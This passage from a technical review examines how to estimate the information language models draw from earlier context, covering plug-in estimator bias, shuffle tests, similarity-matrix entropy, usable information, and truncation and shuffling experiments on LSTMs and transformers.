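| Finding longer paths in a graph | 0.59 | 0.49 |

An error of 0.75 leaves 56% of the squared length unexplained. This isn't surprising for a compressor that reduces 591,360 numbers, on average, to one of 256 codes. A code can also have a high error yet keep the information that matters for the next token. Nor does a low error prove that a code is good, because if all the vectors share a large common component, a decoder that always outputs the average vector will score well below 1.

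For web text, the researchers expected errors to stay relatively high because the samples have little structure in common. Larger encoders reduced the errors. Larger codebooks generally helped too, until compressor size or task complexity became the limit.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Even with perfect codes, a finite sample can make unrelated variables look related. Suppose we toss two independent fair coins together twice. The probability that both coins change between tosses is one quarter. If they do, each coin's result determines the other's within the sample, and the plug-in estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is zero, so it averages 0.25 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

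For large samples, there is a simple formula for this bias. If every pair of codes can occur and the N samples are independent, the plug-in estimate exceeds the true value by an average of about

(K_A − 1)(K_Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where K_A and K_Y are the numbers of codes. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give this formula for recordings of neurons, with stimuli and binned responses as the two variables. With 1,024 block codes and 64 decision codes, it comes to 0.46 bits for 100,000 samples and 0.07 bits for 640,000.

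Ustaomeroglu and colleagues print the same expression with a minus sign, so they add the correction to their estimate when they should subtract it. Small samples tend to push the estimate up, as Treves and Panzeri found in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, one of the papers Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite for the correction.

The sign also follows from a result in Paninski (2003), *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*. The plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low, by about (m − 1)/2N in natural units when m values are possible. Mutual information is H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y), so its bias is

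[−(K_A − 1) − (K_Y − 1) + (K_A K_Y − 1)] / 2N = (K_A − 1)(K_Y − 1) / 2N

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. The joint entropy has by far the most possible values, and it enters with a minus sign, so its shortfall raises the estimate. The mistake is easy to make because the correction for an entropy really is an addition. (Paninski's text has a small slip of its own here, with −1 as the last term of the product where the algebra gives +1, but this makes no practical difference.)

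Adding the correction would double the error, from 0.46 to 0.93 bits in the example with 100,000 samples. The sign error probably did little harm in practice. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mostly report uncorrected estimates, and they found essentially the same values with another of Paninski's estimators, one that minimises a bound on the worst-case error. That agreement suggests either that their samples were large enough for the bias to be negligible or that their code has the right sign. They say only that the number of samples behind their counts is very large compared with the number of codes. Each compressor in the web-text experiment trained on 640,000 sequences, but the counts may come from a different number.

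The bias also distorts normalised values. Suppose two blocks truly share 2 bits and 0.2 bits with Y, a ratio of 0.1. Adding a bias of 0.46 bits to both raises the ratio to 0.27, while a bias of 0.07 bits raises it to 0.13. The order of the blocks doesn't change, but this kind of bias produces a long tail of small positive values.

### When the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that every pair of codes is possible. Panzeri and Treves also derive a version for tables with impossible pairs, in which the bias depends on how many Y codes can occur with each A code. If A determines Y and both have 64 equally common codes, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs can occur. The estimate then equals the entropy of a single code, and the bias is negative. Paninski notes that the bias can also be negative when every pair is possible but most of the probability falls on a few of them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues,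 however, state that every pair has positive probability in their experiments, which is what the positive formula assumes.

Correcting for impossible pairs requires knowing which pairs are impossible, and a pair that is missing from the sample may just be rare. Panzeri and Treves use a Bayesian method to estimate the number of possible responses to each stimulus. In a simulation with 16 stimuli and 16 response bins, their correction was accurate with about 16 trials per stimulus, while the uncorrected estimate needed about 256 for similar accuracy. Corrections that counted only the observed bins as possible, or counted all of them, were not much better than no correction.

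The formula also needs many more samples than possible pairs. There are 65,536 pairs of block and decision codes, so 100,000 samples provide only about 1.5 per pair. Paninski derives a more accurate expression for this range when all values are equally likely. For independent codes, it gives a bias of 0.54 bits instead of the formula's 0.46. With 640,000 samples, both give 0.07 bits.

Repeating the experiment may not reveal the problem, because a plug-in estimate usually has low variance even when its bias is large. Several runs with different seeds can agree closely and all be too high. By Paninski's worst-case rule of thumb, bias remains the larger source of error for a table of this size until there are about 35 million samples.

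Paninski's analysis also requires the researcher to choose the codes before seeing the data, so it is safer to train the compressor on one set of prompts and count codes on another. The samples also have to be independent. Ten blocks from the same article usually share a topic and a style, so they provide less evidence than ten blocks from different articles. Using the total number of blocks in the formula then makes the bias look too small.

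### Counting triples

Conditional mutual information needs a third code, for the recent state R. The obvious method is to count triples of codes and compute

I(A;Y|R) = H(A,R) + H(Y,R) − H(A,Y,R) − H(R)

If every triple can occur, putting the bias of each entropy into this expression gives

K_R (K_A − 1)(K_Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The bias for pairs is multiplied by the number of codes for R because the calculation estimates a separate table of A against Y for each value of R, and each table gets only a share of the samples.

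With 64 codes for R, there are about 4.2 million possible triples. The table below gives the bias according to the simple formula and Paninski's more accurate expression when the codes are equally common and unrelated, so the correct answer is zero.

| Samples | Pairs, simple formula | Pairs, unrelated codes | Triples, simple formula | Triples, unrelated codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 29.8 | 4.8 |
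| 640,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

(All values are in bits.)

A bias of 29.8 bits is impossible, since a code with 64 values has at most 6 bits of entropy. The simple formula fails here, but more accurate figures still show a large bias. With 100,000 samples, each combination of A and R occurs about 1.5 times on average. Knowing A and R therefore almost identifies Y within the sample, and the estimate is 4.8 of a possible 6 bits even though A is useless for predicting Y. Taken at face value, this estimate would imply that the recent state holds very little information about Y and that later attention has to retrieve almost all of it.

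Reducing the bias for triples to 0.07 bits would take about 41 million samples, and the usual corrections cannot substitute for that much data. Paninski shows that when samples are very scarce compared with possible values, the standard correction recovers only half a nat (0.72 bits) of the amount by which entropy is underestimated. The jackknife, a common alternative, recovers one nat (1.44 bits). If the number of possible values grows sufficiently faster than the number of samples, no estimator converges to the true value for every distribution.

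Using fewer codes for R reduces the bias proportionally, but information lost from R in the coarser code can then be counted as direct dependence. A small codebook and a small sample therefore both exaggerate direct dependence, and reducing one error tends to increase the other.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid triples by subtracting one value based on pairs from another. The chain rule allows this, with

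I(A;Y|R) = I(A,R;Y) − I(R;Y)

In their case, R is the last position of a 16-token block and A is the other 15 positions. To get the information about Y that A adds to R, the chain rule requires subtracting I(R;Y), but their appendix subtracts I(A;Y). The result is I(R;Y|A), which is the information that the last position adds to the other 15.

The correct subtraction would need a code for the state at the last position in each layer. With 64 such codes and 640,000 samples, its bias would be just under 0.07 bits, far less than the bias from counting triples. But separately trained codes need not obey the chain rule. The compressor for the whole block has to divide 10 bits among 16 positions, so it may drop information about the last position that a compressor for that position alone would keep. The block's code can then share less information with Y than R's code does, which makes the difference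 negative. Using the pair of codes for A and R instead of one code for the block would prevent this, but it would require counting triples again.

### Shuffling within each value of R

A shuffle test can show whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that A adds no information about Y once the code for R is known. To simulate it, one randomly shuffles the A codes among samples that share the same code for R. This preserves the relation between A and R and the relation between R and Y, but removes the link between A and Y within each value of R.

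One then computes the conditional estimate on, say, 999 shuffled datasets. If the real estimate is larger than all of them, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. With independent samples, the test is valid even when the estimate has a large bias, because under the null hypothesis the real dataset and the shuffled ones are equally likely to produce any given value. In the example above, the shuffled estimates would also be around 4.8 bits, so an estimate of that size would not be evidence of direct dependence.

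Shuffling A across the entire dataset would work less well because it also breaks the relation between A and R and creates combinations that never occur in the real data. This changes the bias, so the shuffled estimates are no longer a fair comparison.

Panzeri and Treves warn against correcting an estimate of ordinary mutual information by subtracting the average shuffled estimate, because shuffling fills cells of the table that are impossible in reality and can greatly overstate the bias. This can also happen within a single value of R. Suppose 10,000 samples share one R code, and within them A determines Y, with 64 equally common codes for each. The plug-in estimate is too low by about 0.005 bits. The shuffled data have an upward bias of about 0.29 bits, so subtracting it would increase the error from about 0.005 bits to about 0.29.

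The test has little power when most values of R occur only once or twice. A value that occurs once can't be shuffled and contributes zero to the estimate. If raw hidden states replaced the codes, each value would occur only once, so the estimates from the real and shuffled data would all be zero. A significant result applies only to the codes, not to the full recent state.

### Estimators that keep the full vectors

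Several methods avoid hard codes for some or all of the variables:

| Method | Input | Output | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Full vectors for A, R and Y | An estimate based on how many samples lie close together in all three variables, compared with subsets of them | Vectors with many dimensions, where all distances are similar |
| Contrastive network | True pairs mixed with shuffled ones | A lower bound on mutual information | Large values, since picking the true partner from K candidates can't establish more than log₂ K bits |
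| Two classifiers | R alone for one, A and R for the other | The difference in their loss when predicting Y's code | Classifiers that make poor use of their input |

The contrastive method gives a lower bound on ordinary mutual information. Subtracting the bound for R from the bound for A and R together gives an estimate of conditional mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true value.

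Without assumptions about the data, the sample size also limits how large a mutual information any estimator can establish. Suppose A and Y are identical and all 640,000 samples are different. The variable might have infinitely many values, but one with about 640,000² equally likely values would also produce no repeats more often than not. The sample therefore can't rule out a mutual information as low as 39 bits, however large the true value is. This limit matters for raw decision states but much less for a decision code with at most 6 bits.

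The two classifiers measure usable information. When Y is a vector and the loss is squared error, this measure also depends on the scale of Y. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show for linear predictors that doubling every number in Y quadruples the result, although the predictors have learned nothing more. Predicting a discrete code with the usual log loss avoids this problem.

### Entropy from a matrix of similarities

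Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, estimate information from how similar the vectors in a sample are to one another. Their framework, InfoRidge, takes the hidden state at the last position for each of N prompts and scales it to length one. It then fills an N × N matrix with the similarities exp(−‖u_i − u_j‖²/2) and divides the matrix by its trace, which gives a matrix G. The entropy is

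H(G) = −tr(G log G)

The entropy is zero if all the vectors are the same and log N if no vector has any similarity to another. To compute the joint entropy of two variables, InfoRidge multiplies their matrices entry by entry and rescales the result. The mutual information is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy.

This method requires no codebook or counting, but the result depends on how the researcher defines similarity. Under this formula, two unit vectors at right angles still have a similarity of 0.37, so the method never treats two states as completely distinct. Chang and colleagues tried two other similarity functions and found that the values changed while the pattern across layers stayed the same.

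In one experiment, GPT-2 Small was trained to continue arithmetic progressions modulo 13 while ignoring random numbers attached to each term. For each layer, the experiment measured the mutual information between the hidden state at the last position and the embedding of the correct next token, as well as the accuracy of predictions made from that layer.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli |
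|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that information about the target peaks before the last layers, which specialise in memorised patterns at the expense of generalisation. Their results fit this conclusion only loosely. The estimate falls by more than half between layers 11 and 12, but accuracy hardly changes. For modulus 13, accuracy is 100% at both layers, so both hidden states determine the correct token and neither can have lost Shannon information about it. For other moduli, most of the drop in accuracy occurs between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate is flat. The fall in the estimate at layer 12 more likely reflects a change in the geometry of the vectors than a loss of information.

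InfoRidge also measures the information between the target and the change that a layer makes to the hidden state, which Chang and colleagues describe as the additional information from that layer. But measuring what the layer adds would require conditioning on the state before it, which this quantity doesn't do. If a layer writes a second copy of information about the target that the state already contains, the change is informative about the target even though it adds nothing new.

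### Splitting information by the length of context

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) simplify the problem by conditioning on tokens, which are already discrete. They scale each hidden state to length one and compare it with 100 random directions. A softmax turns the 100 similarities into a soft assignment, so a state can belong partly to several directions. They average these assignments over many states to get a probability distribution over the directions, compute its entropy, and average the entropy over layers. They set the softmax temperature according to the number of dimensions, because in high dimensions the similarities become so uniform that the states would otherwise look evenly spread.

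The mutual information between the states Z and a label is the entropy over all states minus the average entropy over the states with the same label. The labels are the current token, the last two tokens, the last three and the last four. The chain rule then separates what each extra token contributes. With u for the current token and v for the one before it:

I(Z; u, v) = I(Z; u) + I(Z; v | u)

The last term is the information a state holds about the previous token beyond what the current token provides. It is zero at the embedding row and becomes positive only if attention has brought in information. It therefore measures how much nearby context has reached a position. It doesn't involve the decision state, so it can't show whether the output uses that information or whether later layers bring in more.

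Conklin and colleagues found that, on 10,000 samples of web text, the last four tokens account for most of the information in the OLMo2 models. The 1-billion-parameter version held more information about the current token and less about context than the larger ones. Across 47 open-weight models from six families, those with less information about the current token tended to score higher on six benchmarks (correlation −0.38), as did those with a larger share of their information about the preceding tokens.

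Rare sequences bias this estimate in the same way that rare codes bias a plug-in estimate. If a four-token sequence occurs once, its entropy is computed from a single state, which is usually more concentrated than an average over many occurrences. This makes the sequence look more informative than it is, and the bias grows with each added token. Conklin and colleagues consider their estimates reliable for up to three tokens, where they begin to settle by about 5,000 samples, and include four-token results mainly for reference. They argue that using the same text for every model keeps the comparisons fair. Shared text helps, but models from different families often split it into different tokens, so a sequence that is common for one model can be rare for another.

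## Removing or disturbing earlier text

A simple way to find out whether a prediction depends on earlier text is to change that text and run the model again. This requires only the model's output probabilities, not a codebook or access to hidden states. But it measures direct and indirect dependence together, so separating them requires other methods. For example, deleting "Fido" from "Fido is a good" removes the name from its own column of the grid and from every later hidden state that attention would have copied it into. If the prediction changes, the name mattered, but the last position may have held it since the lower layers or retrieved it near the top.

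### Four ways to change the text

Each test keeps the recent text intact and changes what comes before it. Truncation removes the earlier text. Shuffling reorders its words, across the whole stretch or only within sentences. Deleting certain classes of words, such as everything except nouns, leaves the remaining words in order. Replacement swaps the earlier text for unrelated text of the same length, so the recent text keeps its position in the input.

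Truncation may leave the prompt starting in the middle of a sentence, and it moves the remaining tokens to new positions. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, argue that this does little harm, because developers usually train models on chunks of text that begin at arbitrary points in a document. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, keep the positions unchanged by supplying the whole prompt and hiding its earlier part with an attention mask. This amounts to truncation if the mask hides the earlier tokens from every recent position. If it hid them only from the last position, the other recent positions could still relay their content to it.

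Researchers then compare the original and altered runs by measuring either how much the loss rises on the actual next token or the KL divergence between the two full next-token distributions. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the actual next token.

In the earlier example, the full prompt gives "dog" 75% and "cat" 25%, and the prompt without "Fido" gives each 50%. The KL divergence between these distributions is 0.19 bits. Removing "Fido" raises the loss from 0.415 bits to 1 bit if the next word is "dog", and lowers it from 2 bits to 1 if the next word is "cat". The divergence is the average of these changes, weighted by the full-prompt probabilities: 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.19. It therefore doesn't depend on which word actually comes next.

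Cífka and Liutkus prefer KL divergence because a text often has several plausible continuations, and the loss depends on only one of them. They also point out that the divergence measures how much the output changes, regardless of how good the full-context prediction was.

### What the KL divergence guarantees

Write e for the earlier text, c for the recent text and x for the next token. The full-context model predicts p(x|e,c). Let q(x|c) be any prediction from the recent text alone, whether it comes from the truncated model or another predictor. If x is sampled from the full-context model, the best possible prediction from c is the average of the full-context predictions over all the earlier texts that could precede it:

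p(x|c) = Σ p(e|c) p(x|e,c)

Putting this average between the two predictions splits their log ratio in two:

log₂ [p(x|e,c) / q(x|c)] = log₂ [p(x|e,c) / p(x|c)] + log₂ [p(x|c) / q(x|c)]

Now average both sides over e, c and x. The left-hand side becomes the mean KL divergence between the full-context prediction and q. The first term on the right becomes the conditional mutual information between the earlier text and the next token. The last term doesn't contain e, so averaging over the earlier texts leaves a KL divergence between p(x|c) and q(x|c):

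mean D[p(x|e,c) ‖ q(x|c)] = I(E;X|C) + mean D[p(x|c) ‖ q(x|c)]

The last term is never negative, so the measured divergence is at least I(E;X|C). The excess is q's error in predicting from the recent text. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) uses the same decomposition for predictors that use only the last few observations in a sequence. If the recent text is only the last token, I(E;X|C) is the conditional mutual information at the embedding row, with the next token in place of the decision state.

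In Chedid's example of two equally likely contexts, the full-context prediction is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), and the information is 0.53 bits. If the truncated model predicts (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is 0.05 bits in the first case and 1.65 bits in the second, for a mean of 0.85 bits. The excess of 0.32 bits is the divergence of the best truncated-context prediction, (0.5, 0.5), from (0.8, 0.2). Using the mean divergence as an estimate of the information would therefore overstate the information by 60%.

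The prompts can be real text because only the next token has to follow the model's distribution. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so one can compute the average without sampling. The order of the two distributions matters because the reverse divergence, of the truncated prediction from the full one, can be smaller than the information.

The argument needs a small adjustment for shuffling and deletion, because the altered prompt still contains part of the earlier text. If c stands for everything that survives, including the shuffled or remaining words, the same steps show that the divergence is at least the information destroyed by the shuffling or deletion.

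It is hard to separate the information from the excess in practice, because computing p(x|c) would require many different earlier texts for the same recent text, and a recent passage of a hundred words usually occurs only once in a test set. One can still tighten the bound by training a new predictor to imitate the full-context model from the recent text alone. Improving this predictor lowers the mean divergence, which can't fall below I(E;X|C).

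### Why a difference in loss guarantees less

On real text, the next token follows some unknown distribution r(x|e,c) instead of the model's. The mean rise in loss after truncation is then

I_r(E;X|C) + mean D[r(x|c) ‖ q(x|c)] − mean D[r(x|e,c) ‖ p(x|e,c)]

where I_r is the information that the earlier text provides about the real next token. The truncated model's error increases the difference in loss, and the full-context model's error reduces it. The result can therefore be above or below the information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) makes the general point that each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information.

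The difference can be negative even when the model depends heavily on the earlier text. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are equally likely whatever came before, but the full-context model alternates between assigning them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The truncated model correctly assigns each word 0.5. Removing the earlier text lowers the average loss from 1.74 bits to 1, although that text provided 0.53 bits of information about the model's own predictions. If the earlier text is informative but the model doesn't use it, both runs give the same loss.

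*Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) equates the two measures by describing the difference in a real token's log-likelihood under full and local context as that token's contribution to the KL divergence. The average of these differences is a KL divergence only if the tokens follow the full-context model's distribution. Negative differences still indicate that the distant text affected the prediction. The method uses the absolute difference to choose where to adapt the model, and ignoring negative differences reduced performance by 3–5% across tasks.

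Together, the two losses limit how different the predictions can be. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) proves such a limit for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that can't exceed 1 bit. But with a loss of 2 bits in each condition, the limit is 0.94 bits, which hardly restricts the predictions.

### Usable information

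Usable information makes the loss difference into a well-defined quantity by specifying who is predicting. Let V be a class of predictors, such as all transformers of a certain size. The usable information in the earlier text, beyond the recent text, is

I_V(E → X | C) = lowest loss in V given C − lowest loss in V given E and C

One can estimate the usable information in earlier text by training one model with that text and another without it, then comparing their losses. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defined this measure for a single input, and *Conditional probing* (2021) extended it to several, so it can also measure the information an input adds beyond a baseline.

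*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) illustrates the definition with a prompt that contains a password's hash, the scrambled form in which computers store it. The hash almost determines the password, so the Shannon information about the password is high, but the usable information is practically zero because no known efficient predictor can reverse the hash.

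If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. If V is restricted, usable information is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information (*Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, 2023), because the restriction affects both losses. Usable information can't be negative if the predictors can ignore the extra input, but its value for a single example can be negative, and so can an estimate from held-out text.

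Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that doubling a continuous target quadruples the result, but this depends on using squared error as the loss. Using squared error is equivalent to predicting a bell curve of fixed width. If the predictors can also fit the width, the gain becomes half the logarithm of the ratio of the mean squared errors. For example, if the earlier text reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 1, the gain is 0.79 bits. Doubling the target quadruples both errors, so the gain stays the same. The objection therefore applies more to a particular choice of V than to the definition itself.

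It doesn't apply to next-token prediction, because a token is a label and has no scale. However, different models divide text into tokens of different lengths, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) therefore converts losses and context lengths to characters.

### Altering the context of an LSTM

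Before transformers dominated language modelling, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, 2018) ran similar tests on an LSTM, a network that reads one token at a time and carries a state forward. They trained it normally on newspaper articles from the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2, and altered the context only during testing.

The effects were measured in perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. Text beyond the latest 150 tokens for Penn Treebank, or 250 for WikiText-2, improved perplexity by only about 1% on average, but the effect varied widely between words. Predictions of frequent words were hardly worse without context beyond 50 tokens, while predictions of infrequent words benefited from more than 200 tokens. Determiners such as "the" needed only about 10 tokens.

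Shuffling words within short spans had a negligible effect on the LSTM's loss when the spans were more than 20 tokens back, and shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference. Replacing those distant words with a random sequence from the training set increased the loss, so the LSTM's predictions depended on which words occurred there but not on their order.

To find out which words mattered, Khandelwal and colleagues deleted all content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than five tokens back. Perplexity rose by about 65%, compared with 17% when they deleted the same number of words at random. Deleting function words raised it by about 15%, much the same as random deletion. Beyond 20 tokens, only deleting content words had a sizeable effect. The random deletions are needed as a control because deleting any words also shortens the context.

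These experiments also show why tests on text can't separate stored context from retrieved context. A standard LSTM has no attention, so it must carry any context it uses forward in its state, while a transformer can retrieve a word from its original position. Truncation still produces the same kind of curve for both networks, with loss falling as more context is kept and then leveling off.

Khandelwal and colleagues call their measured losses upper bounds because an LSTM trained on shuffled or shortened text would probably have performed better on it.

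### Retraining on the altered text

O'Connor and Andreas addressed this by training a new model for each alteration. They used the GPT-2 architecture and trained every model from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. One model had up to 512 tokens of context, and another also had the 512 tokens before those. The rest had an altered version of the earlier 512 tokens, with a special token separating it from the intact text.

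They expressed the result as a share of the usable information in the earlier 512 tokens:

(loss with altered text − loss with full text) / (loss without earlier text − loss with full text)

A value of 0 means the alteration removed none of the usable information, and 1 means it removed all of it. The mid-range results are for the first 256 tokens after the altered text. The long-range results are for the next 256, which have at least 256 intact tokens before them. Both are averages over two training runs.

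| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the whole stretch | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within sentences | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |
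| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |

Replacing the context with text from slightly earlier in the same article removed more than half the usable information, even though that text usually has the same topic. Distant context therefore provides more than the topic. Changing the order of whole sentences had a fairly small effect, so the words and their local combinations seem to matter most. In the mid-range condition, deleting everything except nouns removed 20% of the usable information, and keeping verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%.

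In the detailed results, shuffling words within sentences removed 55% of the long-range information, and deleting everything except nouns removed 20% of the mid-range information. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that each manipulation removes less than 15% at both ranges.

The percentages are also shares of a small total. Increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4%, or about 0.06 bits per token. If that is roughly the total for the long-range condition, shuffling all the words raised the loss by only about 0.05 bits per token. The contrast with the LSTM, which was insensitive to word order beyond 50 tokens, is therefore smaller than it appears from the 84% figure.

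For long-range context, models trained on content words alone predicted held-out text better than models trained on the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that it reduced overfitting, since perplexity was roughly 11% worse on held-out text than on the training text. In a follow-up, they filled the space left by deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back. Usable information rose by 0.2% at mid-range and fell by 0.6% at long range, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

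More recent evidence supports one part of that explanation. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026), models trained on the TinyStories dataset had a wider gap between training and test loss when they received more context. Test loss still fell as context grew over most of the range, then levelled off. More context can therefore increase overfitting while still improving predictions.

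O'Connor and Andreas also tested a model on altered text without training it on the alterations. During training, they had randomly replaced the first 512 tokens with padding so that the model would be used to padding. In the mid-range condition, shuffling words within groups of three, or moving these groups within sentences, again did the least damage. Deleting word classes had a large effect, but models trained on the same deletions lost little or nothing. Much of the damage to the model not trained on them must therefore have come from unfamiliar input.

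Retraining on the altered text measures what a class of models can extract from it. It doesn't show what one particular model does with its context, because the retrained model is a different one. Testing without retraining keeps the model fixed, but the result also reflects how poorly the model handles prompts very unlike its training data.

### Scoring each added token

Truncation at a few chosen lengths can't show which earlier words made the difference. In context length probing, Cífka and Liutkus compute the prediction at every context length from 1 token up to 1,023. They then measure the KL divergence D(c) between the prediction with the longest context and the prediction with the latest c tokens. The score of the token c places back is the drop in divergence when it joins the context:

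score(c) = D(c − 1) − D(c)

Suppose that for "Fido is a good", D is 1.2 bits with "good" alone, 1.1 with "a good", 1.1 with "is a good" and zero with the full prompt. The scores are 0.1 for "a", 0 for "is" and 1.1 for "Fido". They add up to the initial 1.2 bits because the intermediate terms cancel. A score can be negative if adding a token moves the prediction further from the full-context prediction.

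Each score measures what a token adds to the text after it, so it depends on the order in which tokens are added, like the terms of the chain rule. If a prompt mentions Fido twice, the later mention gets most of the credit and the earlier one may score zero, even if the model attends to both. Cífka and Liutkus warn against reading a high score as a token's importance in isolation. The score also doesn't show which position the model read the information from.

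A single run on a window of text gives a prediction at every position in the window, each based on a different amount of context. Sliding the window forward one token at a time therefore covers all combinations of position and context length with about one run per token of the document. This takes much less compute than a separate run for each combination.

Cífka and Liutkus tried this on two GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using eight English documents totalling 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement from larger models came with contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss levelled off at 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but their loss kept falling as the context grew, and beyond 162 tokens it was lower than for ordinary nouns. The average size of the scores fell roughly as a power of distance. Eight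 documents are a small sample, but the result for proper nouns makes sense, because a name is hard to guess until the text has mentioned it.

### How much recent models depend on distant text

Scheibner and colleagues measured how loss changes with context length on thousands of long web pages, using OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own. The loss kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Wikipedia articles showed a similar decline, but poems seemed to reach a plateau. In their own model, the loss with short contexts settled early in training, while the loss with long contexts improved much more slowly.

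They conclude that direct dependencies in the text extend over these distances. "Direct" here refers to statistical links between distant characters, however a model obtains the information, and not to direct dependence in a network. They also consider another explanation: the whole text shares a hidden variable, such as its topic, and more context helps the model identify it. A model could do this gradually, storing its latest estimate in the recent states, so the long decline in loss doesn't imply that upper layers attend to text thousands of characters back.

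*Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Shim, 2025) measured the entropy of the model's prediction instead of its loss, using passages from three books. The table gives the averages in bits.

| Model and book | 3 tokens | 30 tokens | 300 tokens | 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 11.63 | 1.40 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
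| Llama 3.3 70B, *Ulysses* | 11.21 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Kant's *Critique of Judgement* | 11.58 | 3.16 | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 6.30 | 2.43 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, *Ulysses* | 6.32 | 4.39 | 3.89 | 3.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Kant's *Critique of Judgement* | 6.42 | 3.76 | 3.21 | 3.25 |

Entropy changes little between 300 and 600 tokens, and it rises slightly in four of the six rows. But these numbers are poor evidence that models make little use of distant text. Shim suspects that Llama 3.3 had memorised *Alice*, because its entropy falls almost to zero. The result for *Ulysses*, a much less predictable book, is nearly as low and just as suspicious. Once a model has enough context to identify a memorised passage, it can predict the next word without any earlier text.

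The values at three tokens are also odd, because the larger model is almost twice as uncertain as the smaller one. This may reflect its poor handling of very short fragments more than any property of the text. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Scheibner and colleagues found that Qwen3's entropy was systematically lower than its loss, a sign of overconfidence.

Vakilian and colleagues looked for the shortest recent context sufficient for each prediction, rather than averaging over all tokens. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on texts including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. They counted a context as sufficient if the model's top choice was the actual next token and its probability was at least 20 percentage points higher than that of the second choice. Of the sequences of up to about 7,000 tokens, 75–80% needed no more than the last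 96 tokens.

This result covers only tokens that the model already predicted correctly and confidently with the full context, which probably favours easy tokens. The criterion also doesn't count changes that leave the same token most likely. If the probability of the correct token falls from 99% to 60%, the shorter context still counts as sufficient.

Predictions needed more context when Vakilian and colleagues required the whole distribution to be similar to the full-context one, using a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Short contexts were still enough in most cases under a loose threshold. Under a stricter threshold, many predictions needed nearly the full text, though mainly in the shorter documents.

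Theory gives a reason to expect distant text to have a small average effect. Sharan and colleagues show that if the past and future of a sequence share I bits of information, the best predictor using only the latest ℓ observations has an average KL error of at most I/ℓ. The chain rule divides the shared bits among the future observations, so only a limited number of those observations can depend strongly on the distant past. For a process with 1,024 hidden states, I is at most 10 bits, so a window of 100 observations leaves an average error of at most 0.1 bits, however far back the dependencies reach. They see this partly as a warning that average prediction error is a poor test of long-range memory.

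Truncation can be much more damaging in question-answering tests, which concentrate on cases where the distant text is needed. *LooGLE v2* (2025) kept the beginning and end of long documents and removed the middle. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 16.04% with 16,000 tokens of context to 24.16% with 128,000, as more of the middle was restored.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, on BABILong, a benchmark that hides a few relevant facts in long stretches of filler. On the simplest task, at a length of 32,000 tokens, Opus scored 0.95–1.00 with the full text. Keeping a quarter of the text without regard to content lowered the score to 0.30, because the cut often removed the supporting fact. When the same amount was kept but only filler was removed, Opus still scored 0.95.

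## Blocking attention and replacing hidden states

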